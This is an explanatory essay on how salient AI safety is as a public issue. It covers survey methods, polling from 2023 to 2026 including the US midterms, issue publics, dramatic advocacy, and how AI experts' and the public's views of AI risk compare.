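# Why AI safety has not become a leading public issue, and how salience affects what dramatic advocacy achieves

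## What it means for a public issue to be salient

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The worst such harm is extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all people. Some people who work on AI safety have concluded that making good arguments to officials in private will not be enough. They want AI safety to become a salient public issue, one that is on people's minds and affects their political choices. Most people already tell pollsters that AI worries them and that they want governments to regulate it, but few name it among the problems that matter most to them.

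PauseAI, a campaign group that seeks an international halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, has explained why this gap matters to advocates. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), a post that also appeals for funds, da Rui and Fournes describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, and her constituents write to her about other things. They report that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and asked for more public support, though one politician's remark is thin evidence. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* likewise assumes that most people already want AI slowed down, and attributes part of the problem to a lack of urgency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*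 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), also written by advocates, draws on political science to argue that when the public pays an issue little attention, elites and institutions mostly settle the policy.

### Salience and the things people mistake for it

Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found that the concept of salience was underspecified and sometimes contradictory. A workable definition is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their political choices, whichever side they take.

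Concern is weaker than salience because it only requires people to say that an issue worries them when they are asked about it. Someone who tells a pollster that antibiotic resistance worries her a great deal may not have thought about it for a year.

Salience also doesn't indicate which side a person is on. If one voter wants abortion banned, another wants it legal, and each refuses to vote for any candidate who disagrees, the issue is equally salient to both. A campaign that raises the salience of an issue can therefore rouse the campaign's opponents as much as its supporters.

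Salience is different from strength of feeling. Many people hate changing the clocks twice a year but don't consider the issue when they vote. Still, the two tend to go together. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion*, a study based on a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents about the federal budget deficit, found that people for whom the deficit was more salient held stronger opinions on it and were more likely to sign petitions, write letters and vote. This correlation doesn't show whether the salience or the strong opinions came first.

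Priority is the rank a person gives an issue relative to others. A nurse who thinks about hospital staffing every day may rank it first in March and second in April because a war has broken out, without thinking about staffing any less. Usually, though, attention and priority fall together. Because time and attention are limited, as Alexander Kustov and James Dennison point out in an explainer for the political science site Good Authority (2024), a new crisis often makes people think less about an older issue as well as rank it lower.

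### Four ways of asking

Pollsters usually find out which issues matter to people in one of four ways. The best known is the open question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer offers no list of answers. The other three ways are to ask people to pick one issue from a list, to tick every issue on a list that matters to them, or to rate the importance of each issue separately.

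These methods give wildly different numbers. Imagine an electorate of 100 voters with fixed views about AI:

- Two think about it constantly and regard it as the country's chief problem.
- Eight would put it first if a list reminded them of it, or if the list left out their real first choice, say housing.
- Twenty-five count it among the things that matter, but behind prices or health care.
- Twenty-five hardly think about it, would skip past it on a list, and would still call it "very important" if someone asked them point-blank.
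- Forty do not regard it as important at all.

| Question | Voters who answer "AI" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem (no list) | 2 | 2% |
| Pick one issue from a list | 2 + 8 | 10% |
| Tick every issue that matters | 2 + 8 + 25 | 35% |
| Rate the importance of AI by itself | 2 + 8 + 25 + 25 | 60% |

The share of voters who are reported to care about AI depends on the question pollsters ask, so two newspapers could report 2% and 60% on the same day without either miscalculating. Likewise, a result of 2% last year and 10% this year shows growth only if the pollster asked the same question both times.

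Real polls show this pattern. In *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012), the health policy organisation KFF asked separate groups of likely American voters two kinds of question. When asked directly about the federal deficit, 38% rated it "extremely important" to their vote, but only 8% of the other group mentioned it unprompted. For taxes the figures were 34% and 5%. The economy led on both measures, with 52% rating it extremely important and 59% mentioning it unprompted. The form of the question seems to matter most for issues ranked below the very top, as AI usually has been.

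Part of the reason is that a list reminds people of the issues on it and discourages them from naming others. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 presidential election in which 58% of voters chose the economy from a list of five issues, while 35% named it when given no list. Of those who had no list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. Pew also generally avoids tick-all-that-apply lists because it has found that people answer more accurately when forced to choose. Asking a few questions about AI early in a survey will also produce more mentions of AI when the open question comes later.

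The open-ended question is the best single guide to salience, because people can name an issue only if it comes to mind unaided. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the question experimentally and on balance supported its use. But its wording is a poor fit for AI safety in particular, because it covers only this country and only today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, showed how much this can matter. In September 2009 they randomly assigned about 900 American adults to four versions of the question. Asked about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% for the world today and 14% for the world in the future. It reached 25%, more than for any other problem, when the question was about the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop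 it. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the same four wordings.

The experiment shows that people can worry a good deal about a distant threat when they reflect on it, even if very few name it in answer to the standard question. But the 25% is not the true salience of global warming, because the question directed people to future disasters, and voters choose governments with today's problems in mind.

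### What "most important problem" answers measure

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, the working paper behind a 2005 article in *Electoral Studies*, that the question conflates how important an issue is to people with how bad they think conditions are. Better wording does not remove this problem.

The argument borrows from a standard model of voting. Give each person *i* a weight *b* for every issue *j*, with each person's weights adding up to 1. The weights express importance. Then take the gap between what the person wants (*S*) and what they are getting (*Q*), which expresses the size of the problem. An issue's score as an important problem is the product of the two:

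importance × problem = *b*ᵢⱼ × |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|

The person names whichever issue scores highest. (Wlezien's version can also raise the gap to a power, so that large gaps count for disproportionately more.)

A voter might give national security a weight of 0.6 and prices a weight of 0.3. The country is at peace, so the gap on security is 1, but inflation is high, so the gap on prices is 4. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives security a score of 0.6 and prices a score of 1.2, so the voter answers "prices", although security matters to them twice as much. If inflation then falls and the gap on prices shrinks to 1, the score for prices drops to 0.3 and the voter switches to "security", although the weight and gap for security haven't changed.

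Wlezien checked the idea against Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators as a proxy for economic conditions and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a proxy for foreign threat. Those two series accounted for just over 73% of the variance in mentions of the economy, just under 60% in mentions of foreign affairs, and about 68% in mentions of everything else. The last result is perhaps the most telling, because neither series measures crime or schools. People named other problems when they had less reason to worry about the economy and Russia. The remaining variance is only an upper limit on the effect of changing importance, since it includes ordinary survey error. The foreign-affairs figure is less trustworthy than the economic one because dislike of Russia is itself an opinion, not a condition in the world.

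Researchers have not since found an easy way to fix the "most important problem" question. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to it with answers to a question about the most important "issue", and found them very similar. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found a further ambiguity, which is that some people may name the issue that matters most to them, while others may name the one they see at the top of the national agenda.

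The open-question figure for AI can rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose that five of the 25 voters who rank AI behind something else have inflation first and AI second. If inflation eases, those five may start naming AI, which would raise the figure from 2% to 7%. The figure can also leave out people who care about AI safety, because the harms it is meant to prevent lie mostly in the future. A person might give those harms great weight, see no gap between what they want and what they have today, and never mention them.

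### Issue publics

National percentages also don't show who the concerned people are. An issue public is a group of citizens who care intensely about one issue. Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, and Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, developed it by describing the American public as many such small groups, with most people belonging to very few. Which groups people belong to depends on their self-interest, social identity and cherished values. Members think about their issue often, see the candidates as far apart on it, choose between them on that basis and rarely change their minds about it.

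A politician can have good reason to side with such a group over a lukewarm majority. Suppose 70 of our 100 voters mildly favour a new rule and 30 oppose it, but only two of the 70 would change their vote over it, while ten of the 30 would. A candidate who backs the rule stands to gain two votes and lose ten. Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) builds a general theory on this logic. Hill argues that candidates are more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely, and that those people make themselves known by volunteering, giving money and speaking out. Kustov and Dennison cite gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States as measures with majority support that small, motivated groups have held back. In the book's formal model, however, the outcome depends on the size of each camp as well as its intensity, and candidates sometimes side with the majority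 over an intense minority.

The size of issue publics is less clear. *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger 2023) uses a new method to identify them and concludes that they exist but are smaller and more particular than earlier scholars assumed. If so, the two voters in our electorate who bring up AI unprompted may matter more to a politician than the other 58 who call it important.

### Two hard cases

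If everybody worries about an issue but hardly thinks about it between surveys, and nobody votes on it, concern is high but salience is low. An issue that people think about daily but that doesn't affect how they vote is harder to classify, because it meets half of the definition of salience.

Votes alone are too strict a test of salience. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison used surveys from American presidential elections between 1980 and 2008 to test whether people's positions on an issue predicted their votes better when they considered the issue personally important. Only eight of 48 tests gave a positive and statistically significant result, compared with the two or three expected by chance. An experiment with randomly generated candidates also found little evidence of a consistent effect. These results are evidence against Krosnick's view, but they are not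 decisive, because 36 of the 48 estimates were in the expected direction and many were imprecise. The results could be reconciled with his view if many people who rate an issue as important in surveys are not really members of its issue public.

Few issues would count as salient if salience required a visible effect on votes, because party loyalty drives most voting and voters cannot choose between candidates on an issue where the candidates agree. The better test is whether people act on the issue when they get the chance, by voting on it, writing to legislators, donating or attending events. Legislators can safely ignore an issue that people think about but do not act on.

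The other hard case is an issue salient in only one town. Say a company proposes a data centre outside a town of 5,000 people, and the proposal decides the next council election. A national poll of 1,000 adults would probably include none of the town's residents, so it would not detect their concern. The issue is highly salient to the town but not to the country. Salience is always relative to a particular population, so anyone making a claim about it should specify which one.

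### AI as an issue and AI safety as an issue

The residents of that town might be fighting over water and electricity bills, and have no view on whether advanced AI could escape human control. AI as an issue covers everything people want governments to do about the technology, including its near-term harms, which people face now or expect soon, such as lost jobs, higher power bills or harm to children. AI safety is a much narrower issue. Someone who fears for their job may regard talk of extinction as science fiction, while someone who dreads loss of control may welcome the data centre.

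Surveys easily blur a broad topic with the specific concerns within it. In KFF's 2012 poll, 21% of voters named health care, a category that included the 3% who specifically named Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Answers coded as "AI" can also combine different concerns, so a rise in that category need not mean that anyone is thinking more about severe harm from advanced systems.

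Advocates disagree about whether public concern about AI in general can help reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They argue that campaigning on everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the severe risks. Da Rui and Fournes want public concern to focus on catastrophic risk itself, and are wary of general anti-AI feeling. The first approach has the larger audience, but whether it reduces the severe risks depends on which rules it produces, since a ban on chatbots for children, for example, would do little about loss of control.

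Some activists have turned to dramatic advocacy, meaning action designed to win attention by being unusual, disruptive or involving personal sacrifice, such as blockades and hunger strikes. Critics worry that the actions that draw the most attention also tend to lower support for the movement, a pattern researchers call the activist's dilemma. The effect depends heavily on the audience. A sympathetic audience already agrees with a movement's aims but may not act on them or rank them highly. Suppose 50 of our 100 voters want strict controls on advanced AI, including the two who name AI as the chief problem. After a hunger strike, six of the 50 name it. A poll about the controls would still show 50% support, and a researcher who looked only at that poll would conclude that the hunger strike had no effect.

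## Public concern about AI and its rank among other issues

Since 2023, most Americans have told pollsters that they want AI regulated, and many have said it could threaten humanity, but hardly any have named it as the country's main problem. By the midterm elections of November 2026, opinion of AI had worsened and most Americans opposed having a data centre near them, yet the reported share of voters who had AI in mind ranged from 1% to 56%.

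### Worry in 2023 and 2024

In spring 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Eighteen per cent were very concerned and another 28% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thought people could have taken the question to be about how likely extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

An April 2023 survey asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot. These results are hard to interpret without a comparison to other issues, because most people may not spend their days worrying about crime or climate change either.

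The same survey asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. But 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, so many people who took the possibility seriously still thought another cause was more likely. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar topic might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because they are asked for one.

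Support for action was much more common than worry. About 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed one. Daily worry was less closely linked to a belief that AI might cause extinction than to a general expectation that it would do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity, although the general question may simply have captured a wider range of fears.

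A survey question that lists AI as a possible answer reminds people of it, while an open-ended question does not. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. From the responses, collected between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

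When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, about 17% chose AI. Climate change did worse with the list than without it, with 38% choosing it. Elsey and Moss point out that people wrote down three causes in their survey but seem to have ticked only about two in YouGov's, which would lower most of YouGov's figures. AI did better with the list despite this. Perhaps people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or perhaps they think of it but fear looking silly.

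Dutch survey results are similar. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks. About 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans in that study mentioned AI among their top three causes of extinction. The samples were much smaller than the British one, so the difference between the Dutch and American figures may mean little.

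Even the 9% overstates how salient extinction risk from AI was in Britain. Everyone in the survey had just read a question about human extinction, which most people don't think about on an ordinary day, so the figure measures how readily AI comes to mind once someone is already thinking about extinction.

### Distrust in 2025

By 2025 Americans were evenly divided about how unusual a technology AI was. Gallup's *AI* reports a poll taken from 2 to 15 June 2025 (dates from Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025)) in which respondents chose between two descriptions. Forty-nine per cent chose the view that AI is just the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use for their benefit, and 49% chose the view that it is very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm humans and society.

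Not everyone in the second group was worried about extinction, since harm to society could also mean unemployment or fake videos. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% thought it was just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup inferred that acceptance might grow as more people used AI, but evidence from the following year went against this prediction.

Americans were much less divided about rules. In another Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both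 Republicans and independents favored maintaining the rules.

Advocates of AI safety should be careful with the 80% figure. The pollsters combined safety with data security in one question, so a person worried only about a stolen bank password had reason to agree. They asked about maintaining rules, which sounds more cautious than introducing new ones, and did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two preferences may well conflict, and the survey doesn't show which one people would give up first.

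The best evidence from 2025 on what people meant by unsafe AI comes from Civiqs, an online polling firm that interviewed 10,890 people between 26 April and 27 August. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 65% did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. The firm then asked people to explain in their own words how AI was unsafe, and sorted 4,565 answers by the concern each person expressed most strongly:

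| Main concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| False or mistaken output | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Too little control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Cheating and harm to education | 1% |

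Only 8% of respondents mainly feared that AI would escape human control, and many of them mentioned the film *Terminator*. This is a low estimate of concern about severe harm because each person was counted only once, so someone who wrote mostly about fraud and added a line about superintelligence was counted under fraud. Some who worried about malicious use or weak regulation may also have had catastrophes in mind. But Civiqs left out people who did not think AI was unsafe, so the share of all Americans whose main fear was autonomous AI was probably lower than 8%.

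Still, poll results such as "two thirds of Americans do not trust AI to be safe" mostly reflect worry about chatbots that make things up, scams and unaccountable companies. Worry about AI causing severe harm accounts for a small part of the distrust.

### AI in the "most important problem" series

Every month, Gallup asks roughly 1,000 American adults to name the most important problem facing the country. It has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which would also include a complaint about smartphones.

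Gallup (2025) recorded less than half a per cent for this category in every month from November 2024 to May 2025 except April, when nobody mentioned it. Gallup (2026) recorded 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and less than half a per cent in October and November 2025 and from January to March 2026. Gallup's running table of results, *Most Important Problem*, shows the category below 1% from May to July 2026 and back at 1% in August and September.

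| Period | Months with results | Highest share naming technology |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | 2 | Below 0.5% |
| 2025 | 8 | 1% (December) |
| January–September 2026 | 9 | 1% (April, August, September) |

These figures may reflect a rise, since all four months at 1% came at the end of 2025 or later, but the whole change could come from a handful of respondents. In a sample of 1,000, four people make 0.4%, while five make 0.5%, which rounds up to 1%.

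Gallup lets people name more than one problem, and the answers for September 2026 added up to 133%. People who named inflation could therefore have named AI as well, but hardly anyone gave it even as a second answer. Other categories probably include few answers about AI. Gallup may well have counted a person who said that AI was taking jobs under unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment in September, and fewer than half a per cent named energy. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, the total for AI would have been only 2% or 3%.

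That month, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. An issue can still matter politically when few people name it. In the same month, 1% named abortion, 1% the environment and less than 0.5% guns, yet American politicians still have to be careful about what they say on guns. Those issues have committed issue publics, groups of people who care strongly about a particular issue, and a national sample of 1,000 cannot show whether AI has one too.

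The pattern outside the United States seems to be similar. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked a version of the question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns, and technology was not among them. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that politics ranked first in the United States and only eight other countries.

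### The souring of opinion in 2026

American attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after slowly improving. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and nearly back to the 40% recorded in 2023. Just over half still thought AI did equal harm and good.

Young adults' views had changed the most. Among those aged 18 to 29, 47% thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 27% in 2024. This age group also used generative AI the most in 2025, which is evidence against the idea that using AI makes people like it.

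Fears about work also grew. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%. Fewer people feared for their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. A threat to a person's own job is more likely to stay on their mind than a forecast about the labour market.

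Opposition to data centres was broader still. Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), a Gallup report from May, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September found nearly the same result, with 72% opposed and 21% in favour. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) adds that 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered guardrails on AI important, and that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

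Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported in September that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, although worry was high in Western countries. Advocates who generalise from American polls to "the public" therefore describe an opinion that much of the world does not share.

### What the midterm polls measured

The elections of 3 November 2026 produced the first large set of figures on whether AI influenced how Americans voted, and these figures appear to conflict.

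AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October. According to EconoTimes, 35% of them counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of the five issues on average and could include AI without giving up another. The 35% figure therefore does not measure how many would have put AI first.

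Gallup asked registered voters between 1 and 19 October how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. Thirty per cent rated the construction of data centres extremely important, while 47% gave that rating to the situation in Iran. The word "extremely" makes this a stricter test, but respondents could again give the top rating to as many issues as they liked. Gallup also asked about data centres rather than AI. Someone who likes chatbots may care a great deal about a data centre proposed near their home, and so may a construction worker who wants it built.

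Gallup's two data-centre questions together show how support for a position shrinks as the measure of support becomes stricter. Seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre in May, but fewer than half opposed it strongly. In October, 30% of registered voters considered the issue extremely important.

AI still did not rank near the top of voters' priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities in Gallup's survey. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew Research Center poll considered the economy very important to their vote.

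The figures diverged further after the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports the network's exit polls, describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. By contrast, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his own post-election survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

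*Tech Insider* (2026), a news item from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, repeats a headline that 56% of voters cited AI in their vote. It does not name the pollster or give the question's wording. The number would fit the "over half" in the CBS exit polls, so the headline writer may have turned a result about data centres into one about AI, but this is only a guess. Without a source, the 56% should carry little weight.

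| Survey | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News exit polls, November | Judge data centres as a factor in their vote | Major factor for over half |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Identify the issues most important to their vote, with several allowed | AI: 35% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Rate the importance of data-centre construction | Extremely important: 30% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Give what drove their vote, apparently by choosing from a list | AI: 1% |
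| Gallup, September | Name the country's most important problem, with no list | Technology: 1% |

AI scored lower the more it had to compete with other issues, as in the imaginary electorate of 100 voters. AP-NORC interviewed adults, Gallup interviewed registered voters, and CBS interviewed people who had voted, but such differences in sampling rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 1% and 50%.

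Another result in Buchanan's survey suggests that it would be a mistake to make too much of the 1%. When he asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. These voters had not chosen a candidate because of AI, but they would have welcomed that candidate regulating it. A politician could reasonably conclude that being tough on AI companies is popular, but that being soft on them will lose few votes, at least for now.

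The exit polls also suggest that party loyalty was stronger than feelings about data centres. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that this opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The results would look much the same if data centres had changed no votes and Democrats disliked them more than Republicans did.

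### How far "not salient" still holds

At the end of 2026, AI was still not a national priority, but it had become salient to a sizeable minority of the public. About a third of adults counted it among the issues that mattered to their vote, although few voters put it first. In places where a company wanted to build a data centre, the issue was clearly salient, and voters sided against development in nearly every local ballot measure.

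The growth in AI's salience is harder to establish than the headlines suggest. Most of the midterm questions were about data centres or the election itself, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. Gallup's open-ended question does have earlier results, and the share of respondents naming AI rose from below 0.5% to 1%. The polls are much better evidence that Americans' opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026 than that they thought about it more.

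Concern about AI safety is still widespread but rarely a top priority. Civiqs found in 2025 that 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, though few of them mainly feared loss of control, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September 2026 supported independent safety standards. But at most about 1% of Americans named any kind of technology as the country's chief problem that month, and only a fraction of those can have meant loss of control or extinction. People are less likely to name a danger that lies mostly in the future when asked the standard question about the country's chief problem, so some who take extinction risk very seriously will have answered "inflation", but a politician would still expect to win or lose their votes on inflation.

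The surveys that let people describe the dangers of AI in their own words date from 2025 or earlier, before opinion soured and before AI systems became as capable as they were by late 2026. None of the midterm figures separates voters who feared for their jobs from voters who feared for humanity. AP-NORC did not ask its 35% what about AI had been on their minds, so the share who would have mentioned loss of control could be higher or lower than the 8% in the Civiqs survey.

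Forecasters expect AI to rise in the ranking. On the prediction site Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* gives a combined estimate from 96 forecasters that 11.7% of Americans will name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. That is roughly the share that named the cost of living in September 2026. The increase could happen without any change in the salience of AI safety, if the additional people were all worried about their jobs and electricity bills.

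## Expert warnings about AI and how the news carries them

Prominent AI scientists have warned repeatedly that AI could cause human extinction. In surveys, AI experts as a group think a serious AI disaster is more likely than the public does, but they are also much more hopeful about AI, and they disagree sharply among themselves about extinction. The surveys therefore only partly support the view that experts are alarmed and the public hasn't caught up.

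In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed the 2023 statement,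 did not sign this one.

Such statements show that some very well-informed people are worried, but not how many, because researchers who disagree simply don't sign.

### Experts are more hopeful than the public

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October that year. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Three quarters of the experts and a quarter of the public thought AI would benefit them personally.

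Pew found its experts by listing the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so most of them probably had careers that depended on AI. The sample may also have contained too many men, who were more hopeful than women in both surveys. But this can't explain the gap between experts and the public, because even female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public (36% against 22%).

The two groups agreed about some dangers. Seventy per cent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. They differed most clearly over job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts.

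A newer survey found a smaller gap in optimism between experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

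The difference between 17% and 42% probably doesn't mean that the public became more favorable toward AI, since Gallup found American opinion worsening in 2026. The institute's public panel consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and who may be unusually interested in technology.

### Experts also expect more disasters

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

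| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, 2024) | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses (Pew, 2024) | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information (Pew, 2024) | 70% | 66% |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 57.5% | 42.0% |
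| Median chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 62% | 35% |

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public but also expect more disasters, probably because they expect AI to matter more, for good and ill. The institute asked its panel to place AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The public expected it to be 2037 before AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts expected this by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028.

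However, an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction. The panel thought the most likely causes of such an event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. When the institute asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population, the experts' median forecast for 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

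The largest survey on extinction is older. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave different respondents differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| What might cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
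| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The third row is also strangely high. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Researchers seem to have found the danger more plausible when the question described how it would happen, which suggests that the exact percentages deserve little weight.

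Critics object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk view for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the results would be too pessimistic. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, though the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the results of a 2024 round are still to come, so the published extinction figures describe opinion in October 2023.

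Members of the public give very different numbers depending on how a pollster asks, so the difference between the 5% and a public poll result can't be assumed to be a gap in judged probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million with the wording of the question. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events with their odds.

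Some lay people are far more pessimistic than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event, which adapted a question used by Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so it doesn't represent the public. Metaculus users gave lower estimates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

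### Which experts give severe risk priority

Seventy per cent of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought that society should give AI safety research higher priority than it did. But the survey used a broad definition of such research, and half of the respondents saw a version that included work on bias.

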